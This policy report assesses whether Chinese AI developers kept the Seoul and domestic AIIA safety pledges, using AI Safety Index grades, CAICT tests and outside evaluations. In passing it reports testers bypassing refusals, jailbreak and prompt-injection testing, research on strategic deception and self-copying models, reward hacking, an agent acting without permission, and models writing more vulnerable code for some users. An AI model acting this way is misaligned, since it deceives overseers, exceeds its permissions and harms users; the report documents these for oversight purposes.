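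The domestic pledge omits the remaining two practices. AIIA signatories do not promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws, or to help users recognise AI-generated content. There is no obvious explanation for the omission of flaw reporting, but the law may explain the other, since CAICT's 2026 report treats the labelling of generated content as part of a company's compliance work.

The AIIA text also draws on more than Seoul's list of good practices. Its Commitment I, which covers a named leader, a specialist team and risk management across the life cycle, is close to Seoul's commitments I and VI. Both texts ask companies to set out their processes for handling risks. The domestic pledge therefore keeps much of Seoul's structure for managing risk but leaves out the threshold and the stopping rule, the two parts that would force a company to make a decision.

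Similar wording does not prove that the AIIA drafters worked directly from the Seoul pledge. CAICT's December 2024 report also describes the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House, including strict safety testing before release and sharing experience of risk management with industry, government and academics. These overlap with Seoul's good practices, so the drafters could have taken some points from the American pledge or from both. Singer cites no drafter or earlier draft. But CAICT, which drafted the AIIA commitments, knew the Seoul text well enough to summarise its thresholds and stopping rule in the same month.

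### Why the limits are missing

The drafters probably left out the thresholds and the stopping rule on purpose, since CAICT knew the Seoul text. Singer's explanation is that a government counting on AI for growth could find such limits too restrictive.

The AIIA preamble fits this account because it presents safety as supporting development. But Singer offers the account only as a possibility and cites no official, document or company to support it. Other evidence from the same period shows that Chinese institutions were willing to discuss limits and sometimes to impose them. Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that human control over AI was a red line. By the end of that year, 302 generative AI systems had registered under the 2023 regulation, according to Concordia AI, each after a review that could have kept it off the market. The government does not seem to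 have objected to holding back products as such.

CAICT's December 2024 report gives companies advice similar to the clause missing from the domestic pledge, though CAICT did not ask them to promise it publicly. The report recommends that an organisation first consider delaying or cancelling deployment if it faces a high-priority, high-impact risk that it cannot reduce in the short term. After applying safeguards, the organisation should compare the remaining risk with the level it has decided to accept. This is close to Seoul's commitment IV, but it concerns a system in a particular application and does not extend to stopping development.

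In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which also gave the drafters a Chinese example to follow. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. According to Zhang and colleagues, crossing a red line can lead a developer to restrict further development or public release. A representative of the same laboratory helped launch CAICT's 2025 framework, which has no such lines. A lack of Chinese expertise on thresholds therefore cannot explain why the revised pledge left them out.

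Other explanations are at least as plausible as Singer's. Several signatories do not build frontier models, so thresholds for catastrophic capabilities would mean little to them. Chinese regulators already decide which public services may launch, and they may prefer to keep that decision to themselves. Technical difficulty could also have played a part. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate, and that developers struggle to turn abstract principles into practical requirements. The omission was probably deliberate, but the reason is unknown, since there is no direct evidence for Singer's explanation or any of these.

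### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese company has finished a model and plans to publish its weights in a week. In the last round of testing, outside biologists conclude that the model gives a novice much more help towards a biological weapon than a search engine would. The model normally refuses such requests, but the testers got round the refusals.

A company that signed the Seoul commitments must first decide whether the model counts as frontier AI. If it does, the finding belongs in the risk assessment under commitment I, which covers foreseeable misuse and the effectiveness of safeguards. The company then compares the finding with its own threshold. Its framework should include a biological threshold, because thresholds are meant to align with international agreements that the home government has joined, and China is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. A company without one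 has not carried out commitment II properly, but the stopping rule in commitment IV cannot be triggered without a threshold.

If the model has crossed the threshold, the company may release it only after safeguards bring the remaining risk back below that level. If the company plans to publish the weights, refusal training gives little protection, because anyone who downloads the model can remove that training. The company could try removing the dangerous knowledge from the model and testing again. It could also keep the weights private and offer the model as an online service with filters and monitoring, which the Seoul text allows if the company judges that the risk would then stay below the threshold. If neither option works, the company must not deploy the model. It should report publicly on how it handled the case, but it may withhold details that would help an attacker and share them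 with trusted actors, including the Chinese government, as appropriate.

The Seoul text does not tell a company what to do if its testers are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that further tests would show their models had crossed one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A cautious company would treat the threshold as crossed until it had better evidence, but it would make that choice in its own framework.

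If the company signed only the AIIA commitments, nothing in them requires it to cancel or delay the release. It should have red-teamed the model, but testing the areas in commitment II might not have uncovered the problem. Once it has found the problem, the company must follow its own procedure for responding to risks and take "appropriate" safety measures for the open-source release, but it decides what is appropriate. It could publish the weights with stronger refusal training and a licence that forbids work on weapons, and claim to have kept commitment I.

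Commitment V of the AIIA commitments requires a company to inform the public of potential risks. If the company finds that its model can help to make a biological weapon, it should therefore disclose this in the model's documentation. Unlike the Seoul text, the AIIA commitments have no exception for information that would itself increase the danger. Read literally, they allow the company to publish the model along with this warning and still keep all six promises.

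The 2025 framework would make that outcome harder to defend. Biological weapons are an obvious "high-risk scenario", and a company that released the weights after such a finding could hardly claim to have guarded against misuse. But the company would still choose the precautions, and the framework gives no test for when they are not enough. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both pledges, so the stricter Seoul rule applies to their frontier models. DeepSeek, which also publishes its weights, signed only the domestic pledge and has not publicly promised under either pledge to withhold such a model.

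## Have Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI kept their Seoul promises?

Zhipu has broken its clearest Seoul promise. It promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, but in spring 2026 it told outside researchers that it still had no official one. MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promise days before the summit. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, but it gave no details about MiniMax or 01.AI. For most of the other commitments, there is too little public evidence to tell whether the three companies kept them. Zhipu has since put its name to a framework for open-weight models, which may partly make up for the missed deadline.

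### The missed deadline

Zhipu's admission comes from a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, grades leading AI developers twice a year. It asked the Seoul signatories to choose the description that best fitted their safety framework, and Zhipu chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The word "yet" was part of the questionnaire, so it doesn't show that Zhipu was preparing a framework. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all reported a published framework.

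Zhipu's answer matches the Future of Life Institute's own searches. The institute had already entered "No safety framework publicly found" for the company in the December 2025 edition.

Zhipu's stock-market listing documents are unlikely to contain a framework that the institute missed. The company listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute sent out its survey three months later, on 20 April, so Zhipu could have pointed to anything in the documents that it regarded as an official framework.

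Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has gone further personally than the company has in its policies. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which issued the letter, found that he was the only chief executive among the nine companies it graded to have signed. The letter concerns systems that do not exist yet, so it does not limit the GLM models that Zhipu releases now.

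Elmgren, Singer and Guest, writing in AI Frontiers, covered all three Chinese companies in a single sentence, after noting that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide. They did not explain which commitments they had checked or how. A company could also keep several of the commitments and still not have "fulfilled" them. Later evidence supports the article's judgment of Zhipu on the framework. Its judgment of MiniMax and 01.AI is the only one, and it is a year old.

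### How the Index grades companies

Most of the detailed evidence on Zhipu comes from the Index. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable AI), governance, and information sharing. The Future of Life Institute gathered public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026, and added the companies' survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards rather than ranking the companies. The institute averaged their grades.

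The panel includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, one of the Chinese researchers who endorsed the Seoul pledge when governments announced it. Reviewers received summaries of Chinese regulation so that they would not mark Chinese companies down just for working under a different system.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that it struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. The second problem is serious for Zhipu, because the Seoul commitments require companies to do some things and publish others. A poor grade for disclosure is good evidence that a company broke a promise to publish, but much weaker evidence that it did no testing. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much any one fact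 counted.

### Zhipu against each commitment

The table shows the evidence on whether Zhipu met the framework deadline and the eight numbered commitments. It draws on both editions of the Index and the survey answers. Zhipu itself reported nearly everything in the second column.

| Seoul commitment | Evidence that Zhipu kept it | Evidence that Zhipu broke it | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
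| Framework before the Paris summit | None | Zhipu's survey answer in 2026 | Whether an internal version exists |
| I. Assess risks | Zhipu says it released the same version of its GLM-5 model that went through the final safety tests | None | Which severe risks it tested for, how, and with what results |
| II. Set thresholds | Zhipu reports a policy for models that exceed its "unacceptable-risk" threshold | No published threshold, explanation or example | Whether Zhipu has defined such a threshold internally |
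| III. Describe safeguards | A safety team works on classifiers and on preventing jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's refusals | No published link between safeguards and thresholds | How Zhipu treats risks that remain after it releases a model's weights |
| IV. Set out a response, and stop if necessary | Zhipu says it would notify regulators | No published procedure | Whether Zhipu has ever delayed or withheld a model on safety grounds |
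| V. Keep investing in safety | More than ten technical safety staff in 2026 | None | Comparable figures over time |
| VI. Assign responsibility | Some arrangements for responding to incidents | None | Who decides on a release, and how staff can raise concerns |
| VII. Publish how it carries out I to VI | Answers to three of the institute's surveys | No published account of most of these points | What Zhipu has told the Chinese authorities |
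| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Outside evaluators may publish their results | No published explanation | Whether outsiders had any say in setting thresholds |

Zhipu's survey answers on thresholds are hard to reconcile. It said it had a formal written policy of notifying the regulator, but not the public, when tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The survey defined this threshold as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own safety framework, but Zhipu also said it had published no official framework. It may have an internal framework that contains a threshold, or it may have no threshold of its own and have picked the answer closest to its ordinary duties to Chinese regulators.

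If the first explanation is right, Zhipu may have done part of what commitments II and IV require without publishing it. That would still breach commitment VII, which lets companies withhold sensitive details but not their whole approach.

Reviewers' opinion of Zhipu's testing fell sharply within months. In December 2025 the panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the company a D+ for risk assessment, the best mark outside the top three companies. The panel praised Zhipu for having outsiders test its models before it used them widely in-house, and Zhipu was the only company that let those outsiders publish their results uncensored. In July 2026 it received an F. According to the grading sheet for GLM-5, Zhipu had released the version it tested but gave no details of the evaluations. Anthropic, by contrast, had described its tests for a model of the same period,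 including tests on weapons-related virology and DNA screening.

The panel and the model both changed between editions, so the change in grade does not prove that Zhipu tested less. But commitment I covers severe risks, and a statement that some safety tests took place does not show that any of them concerned biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Zhipu's account of its safety staff also changed. For the December edition, according to the Future of Life Institute, it listed three teams, covering evaluation, safety and post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training), with 20 to 30 full-time technical staff. In 2026 it listed a single "Safety Center" with "10+" staff. The first figure may include staff who mainly improve the product, so the change doesn't prove that Zhipu cut its safety staff, but it does make the company's numbers a weak guide to whether it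 has kept commitment V. In 2026 Zhipu described the team's mission as immediate product safety, such as classifiers and a controller for its online service. Such a controller works only where Zhipu runs the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

Commitment VI is different because a company can assign responsibility for safety without telling anyone. The institute's reviewers found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel at Zhipu and gave it an F for governance. They disagreed on how to interpret this, with some seeing nothing to evaluate and others noting that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. Since this doesn't establish whether Zhipu kept the commitment, its entry for this part of the Seoul pledge is best left blank.

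Of the eight "best practices" that accompany the numbered commitments, Zhipu most clearly keeps the one on helping users to recognise AI-generated content. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers commended Chinese companies for following binding rules on visible labels and hidden watermarks. Zhipu's compliance is little evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect, since Chinese law requires it to label its content anyway.

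The pledge covers only frontier models, but Zhipu can no longer easily argue that its models trail the leaders and that it therefore owes little. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said its GLM-5.3 model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos models because of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. Zhipu's announcement does not prove that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim to have no frontier model. Zhipu has also published no cyber threshold against which anyone could check GLM-5.3.

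### MiniMax and 01.AI

The Index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI. The institute chooses companies mainly by the strength of their models, and for the December 2025 edition it started from the ten best performers on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote between models' answers. Either company could therefore argue, as Zhipu once could, that it had no frontier model and that the commitments on testing and stopping did not yet apply.

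That argument is weaker for the framework, because each signatory promised to publish one by a fixed date. The promise would be pointless if a company could wait until it already had a dangerous model. Short notice is a better excuse. Both companies joined the list only three days before the summit opened, so missing the deadline would have been a smaller lapse for them than for Zhipu, which had almost nine months. But short notice would not excuse the eight further months of silence that AI Frontiers' finding implies.

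MiniMax and 01.AI are both best rated "no public evidence either way" on the eight numbered commitments. No independent body has published an assessment of either company like the one for Zhipu, and it is unconfirmed whether either has issued a framework since October 2025. Zhipu's record should not be applied to them, because they may test more or less than Zhipu does.

### Did signing make a difference?

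DeepSeek and Alibaba offer a rough comparison with Zhipu. Neither signed in Seoul, but both signed the domestic pledge, as Zhipu did, and all three work under the same Chinese rules. If the Seoul signature changed how a company behaved, Zhipu should stand out from the other two. The table gives the grades from the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Index, in that order, with scores on a scale of 0 to 4.3 in brackets.

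| Area | Zhipu (signed in Seoul) | DeepSeek (did not sign) | Alibaba (did not sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D (1.12), then D- (0.88) | D (1.02), then F (0.47) | D- (0.98), then D- (0.87) |
| Risk assessment | D+, then F | D, then F | D, then F |
| Current harms | D, then C- | D+, then D- | D+, then C- |
| Safety frameworks | D-, then D- | F, then F | F, then D- |
| Existential safety | F, then F | F, then F | F, then F |
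| Governance | D, then F | D, then F | D+, then D- |
| Information sharing | C-, then D | C-, then D- | D+, then D |

Zhipu finished ahead of both companies each time, but in July 2026 it led Alibaba by a hundredth of a point. None of the three had published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its summary for each company that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

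Zhipu does differ in how it deals with outsiders. It answered the institute's survey in 2026, as it had for the July 2025 and December editions. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published the replies to the July edition. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply for either of the last two editions. Zhipu also allowed its outside evaluators to publish freely. This openness could mean that Zhipu takes the international pledge seriously, but a company that was already open to foreign researchers would behave the same way and would also be more likely to sign.

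The Index also measures signing directly, so the comparison is partly circular. Three of its ten indicators on information sharing are whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, whether it answered the survey and whether its people endorsed the institute's own letter on superintelligence. Zhipu does well on all three, but in July 2026 it received the same information-sharing grade as Alibaba. On safety frameworks, the reviewers gave companies without one a little credit for signing a pledge, though one reviewer dismissed the pledges as "generic". The grading sheet for that area lists Zhipu under the Chinese pledge instead of the Seoul one, although another sheet records that it signed in Seoul.

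Alibaba did not sign the Seoul pledge, but reviewers credited it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave and with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Mistral, a French company that signed, has published no framework and came last of the nine companies, behind DeepSeek.

There is no visible difference on the pledge's central promise, and a small one in openness that signing may not have caused. The sample is too small to show much more. Three Chinese companies signed, but only Zhipu has grades, and only two other companies can be compared with it. Even a large gap between Zhipu and Alibaba might come from differences in their size, their owners or the people in charge of their safety teams.

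### How the other signatories have done

Most of the leading Western signatories have published frameworks. The July 2026 Index covers six of the 17 non-Chinese companies on the Seoul list, and five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had one. For all 17, only a rough upper limit is available. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, so at most twelve of the 17 had one by the end of that year, unless others had published one earlier and left it unchanged. Non-Chinese companies therefore missed the deadline too, though Zhipu is in the minority among companies with comparable models.

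The frameworks vary widely in quality. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's a B-, the best mark, and xAI's a D, one step above what Zhipu received with no framework. Some companies quantify the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's figures for malicious use are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But the reviewers complained that the thresholds for triggering a response are rarely quantitative, so outsiders have little to check a company's decision against. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group.

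The companies with the best frameworks have also weakened or dropped the hardest promise in them, which was to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all done this, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for instance, replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing under certain conditions. One reviewer thought this retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry.

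It also bears on the stopping rule in Seoul's commitment IV, which has no exception for competition. The companies can reply that the Seoul text allows them to revise their approach if they explain the change publicly, and a published revision at least lets critics object. Zhipu's critics have no stopping rule to compare with its conduct. The Western leaders therefore differ from Zhipu most clearly in what they publish, and less on stopping itself.

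The record on an earlier pledge was no better. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the US government in 2023, using 30 indicators and only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI came first with 83%. The weakest area was protection of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

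None of the 16 companies is Chinese, so the study cannot rank Zhipu against them. It does show what partial compliance with a voluntary pledge usually looks like and how much scores depend on disclosure. A company may protect its model weights well and still score zero because it has published nothing about how it does so.

### Frameworks written in China

An inability to write thresholds does not explain why Zhipu has no framework. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, with its yellow and red lines, together with test results. AI Frontiers reported that the two organisations had used the framework to analyse the risks of Chinese and foreign models, partly with Inspect, testing software developed by Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results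 as a closer match with American and British work in both the risks studied and the methods.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest called this a significant step but said such work was still far less developed in China than in the United States and Britain. Chinese institutions had previously done little work on strategic deception, in which a model misleads its developers to pursue some aim, or on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. By February 2026 the tests also covered agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and models that try to copy themselves when computing resources are scarce. The researchers had begun testing countermeasures.

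A framework of this kind counts towards the Seoul commitments only if a signatory adopts it. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no public framework in June 2026, so none had publicly adopted the Shanghai one. It is unconfirmed whether MiniMax or 01.AI has adopted it. Adopting it would have been an easy way to fulfil the pledge late, since a company could have taken over the risk categories and the structure of yellow and red lines and added its own release procedure.

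Zhipu came closest to keeping its promises in the second half of 2026, when it published a framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai text. The framework is newer than the evidence in the July Index, and it is the strongest reason to doubt that the October 2025 verdict still fully holds. It addresses the risk that matters most for a company that releases its model weights.

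The document by Tse and colleagues meets the Seoul promise only if Zhipu has bound itself to it. It describes how developers of open-weight models in general should manage risk, whereas each company that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set its own thresholds and responses. It is unconfirmed whether Zhipu has adopted the document as policy for the GLM models or applied it to GLM-5.3. If it has, Zhipu has met the main Seoul promise more than a year late. If it has not, Zhipu has helped write a good standard but still has no safety framework of its own.

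## What have the firms that signed at home shown for their promises?

The companies that signed the AIIA commitments have published one set of short descriptions of their own safety work. In July 2025, 18 of the 22 signatories disclosed 43 practices on a website run by CAICT and AIIA. Six months later, CAICT still treated checking them as future work. Outsiders have found weaknesses in several signatories' models, but few of these findings prove that a company broke its commitments, because the signatories promised to test their models without promising any particular result.

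### The July 2025 disclosures

CAICT collected the practices from March 2025 and sorted them under the six headings of the December 2024 text: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. CAICT reported in January 2026 that they cover how companies organise their safety teams, manage risk, set safety risk baselines, red-team their models and respond to emergencies. Publishing them partly fulfils commitment V, to disclose safety measures.

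The website also showed who had joined since December 2024. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that summer's World AI Conference, lists five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. These five and the original 17 make up all 22 companies that CAICT counted in January 2026, so Moonshot AI, Meituan and Xiaomi had still not signed the domestic pledge.

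Four signatories disclosed nothing, and CAICT's report does not name them. At least 13 of the original 17 signatories must have disclosed something, even if all five newcomers did, so most of the large developers on the first list probably did too.

Forty-three practices is a small number for 18 companies, since one from each company under each of the six headings would have made 108. Concordia AI described the entries as brief summaries of "common practices", so some may combine the answers of several companies. It judged them "relatively generic" and found that they did not show in detail what any one company did.

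### What an outsider could check

CAICT's January 2026 report names several signatories and gives examples of their work, but does not identify which examples, if any, come from the 43 disclosures. An example is checkable if someone outside the company could find out that it was false. The table applies this test to four signatories and to DeepSeek.

| Company | What CAICT describes | Closest promise | What an outsider could check |
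|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | AI Infra Guard, a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI component for known weaknesses | IV, infrastructure security | Whether the tool does this, but not whether Tencent scans its own systems with it |
| iFlytek | Code audits and simulated attacks on its training platform, model interfaces and administration pages | IV, infrastructure security | Nothing without iFlytek's records, since CAICT gives no dates, frequency or results |
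| China Mobile | A named set of company guidelines on AI safety risks | I, risk management | What the guidelines require, if China Mobile releases them |
| Alibaba | Risk management throughout a product's life, covering personal information, content, models and intellectual property | I, risk management | Nothing, because this is only a description |
| DeepSeek | No safety practice | None | Nothing |

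Tencent's example is the strongest because it names a product and gives a number. Alibaba's could describe almost any large technology company. Commitment IV asks for regular penetration tests, but iFlytek's example doesn't include how often the company runs them, so readers can't tell whether it kept its promise.

DeepSeek appears in CAICT's report only as a model that other organisations run. CAICT warns that Ollama, a popular tool for running models privately, leaves a port open without any login when people use it to deploy DeepSeek. It also notes that a China Mobile subsidiary built DeepSeek's model into a security system. Neither example shows DeepSeek making its models safer. Concordia AI described in an October 2026 briefing how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, where an AI agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. That work is closer to the frontier research in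 commitment VI than anything CAICT credits to the company.

The foreign examples in CAICT's report are often more specific than the Chinese ones. CAICT names the committee and office that Microsoft set up to oversee responsible AI, but says only that Tencent and Alibaba have also established governance bodies. Its example of how a company can set criteria for frontier risks is OpenAI's framework, which has four risk levels and a rule on which models the company may deploy. Its examples of tests for deception and hidden capabilities all come from foreign laboratories. CAICT had 18 companies' disclosures to draw on by then. It may have preferred famous cases, but its choice of examples suggests that the disclosures contained little on these subjects.

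Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile appear in the report's acknowledgements for their guidance or support. They could have supplied the report's accounts of their own work, and CAICT does not claim to have verified those accounts.

### Was DeepSeek missing from a second round?

In an October 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the 2025 framework. They treated its absence as a reason to watch whether Chinese developers keep their promises.

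A reader commented under the article that this was highly misleading. The reader said the supposed second round was AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader also said DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments, and linked to CAICT's website.

The reader was right about signatures, because CAICT published the framework without a list of companies, so DeepSeek could not have been missing from one. DeepSeek was also still a signatory of the original pledge, since Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the first 17.

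The framework sets out seven commitments, which its preamble describes as a code of conduct (行动守则) open to public supervision. The plan for future work, which covers disclosure and test verification, is in a separate passage of CAICT's announcement. The "signatory companies" mentioned in that passage had presumably signed the December 2024 commitments, since CAICT did not invite anyone to sign the new text.

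The analysts may have meant the disclosures, although their article refers to commitments. Four signatories published no practices, and DeepSeek could have been one of them. The reader who said otherwise gave a public link, which lends the claim some weight, but CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies and so does not confirm it. The dispute gives no reason to think that DeepSeek refused to make a promise or withdrew from one, but it leaves open whether the company described its safety work under the promise it had made.

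### Who checks the disclosures

CAICT, which drafted the pledge, also collected the disclosures and helped to launch the website that carries them. In July 2025 it named test verification (测试验证) as a next step. In January 2026 it still described verification as a future step, writing that the industry could use sandbox trials and work with third parties to ensure that companies' disclosures were true and their measures effective. This suggests that CAICT had not yet checked the 43 practices.

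CAICT gave Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot as an example of what such testing might look like. Companies from several countries had their AI systems tested and audited under one framework, and the organisers published a report on common problems and good practice. CAICT also admitted that the Chinese industry had no authoritative test that everyone accepted, and that results from different institutions were hard to compare.

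The January 2026 report mentions no second round of disclosures, and whether one followed later that year is unconfirmed. But CAICT did invite Chinese companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. These include tests of the security of coding models, the trustworthiness of platforms for developing models and the safety of AI on smartphones. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards.

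These assessments could become the promised verification, but Ding does not connect them to the AIIA commitments. Registration is also voluntary, so a signatory that expected a poor result could choose not to register. A certificate for a coding model also would not confirm that a company has a safety team or an emergency procedure. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) reported that a State Council meeting in June 2026 called for better rules on testing and certification. Such rules may eventually give the certificates more force.

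### What CAICT found when it tested signatories

CAICT has tested models since April 2024 through its AI Safety Benchmark, which it runs with AIIA and more than 30 other organisations. The benchmark uses over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It began with three broad subjects: legal red lines, data security and social ethics. A 2025 revision reorganised it into five, including frontier risks.

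In July 2025, the month of the disclosures, CAICT published test results for 15 coding models from three signatories: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI. Because only four models were rated below medium risk, at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high. The totals do not allow a similar conclusion about DeepSeek or Zhipu.

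CAICT says it builds its test for coding models by taking code from real open-source projects, creating risky cases from it and adding attack techniques to produce malicious instructions. The test set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages and 13 kinds of attack. This testing is close to the red-teaming in commitment II, so the ratings are the nearest thing to a check on that promise. But they do not show that any company broke it. A company could have red-teamed its model, found the same weaknesses and released it anyway, because the AIIA commitments contain no stopping rule.

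CAICT has also found problems in DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company released a month after signing the pledge. In a joint test with Ant Group, another signatory, CAICT found that about 6% of the model's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. A reasoning model such as R1 works through a problem in text before it answers, so sensitive material can appear in that text even if the final answer contains none. Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about paths in a tree, or a string of random garbled characters, could send R1 into reasoning that never stopped. An attacker could use this flaw to waste a provider's computing power, and red-teaming under commitment II is meant to find such flaws.

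However, most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous. One Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to induce it, but ChinAI quotes the finding without naming the model or giving the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, which would help CAICT learn about risks, but it prevents customers and foreign observers from comparing a company's results with its promises.

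In September 2025 Huawei, another signatory, and Zhejiang University launched DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's model designed to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal behaviour (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*). Huawei could report this as 安全 (safety or security) work, though the work gives no assurance about cyberattacks or weapons.

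### Tests from the United States

American evaluators have tested several signatories' models for different weaknesses. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and in cyber tasks it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

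CAISI called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Commitment I commits companies to taking "appropriate" safety measures when they release a model as open source. Since each company decides what is appropriate, Zhipu could argue that mixed safeguards satisfy the pledge. Zhipu seems to have launched its next model, GLM-5.3, more cautiously. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release.

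In May 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials to see how five coding models responded when the user appeared to work for the US government, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Four of the models were Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5), and the fifth was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For these users, the Chinese models produced significantly more vulnerable code, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026).

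The result is relevant to commitment II, but a company could run all the tests named there without varying who the user claimed to be. The trials do not show whether anyone intended the difference. Booz Allen works for the US government and had only one American model for comparison, so someone else needs to repeat the trials. They give no sign that signing the pledge had an effect, since Moonshot had not signed it and its model showed the same weakness as the other three.

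DeepSeek's F in the AI Safety Index cannot replace such tests. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform comes closest to a regular outside check on the signatories. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, severe risks that CAICT's published results mostly leave out. The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 developers around the world. Concordia AI created the platform because developers' assessments of their own models lacked common standards and independent verification, which the 43 disclosures also lack.

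The platform uses public benchmarks to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and it reports a Risk Index for each of the four areas. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, in the year before the first edition, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

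The indices of cyber, biological and chemical risk for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell. The declines happened at about the time the companies were supposed to be carrying out their promises. But Tencent signed the same pledge, and the biological risk index for its Hunyuan models rose steeply, so the pledge alone cannot explain the declines.

Many models had weak safeguards against biological misuse. In one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. These figures cover models from all the developers, so they do not show how each signatory did. In jailbreak tests, Concordia AI tried 31 methods, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Tencent scored 80 or below at least some of the time.

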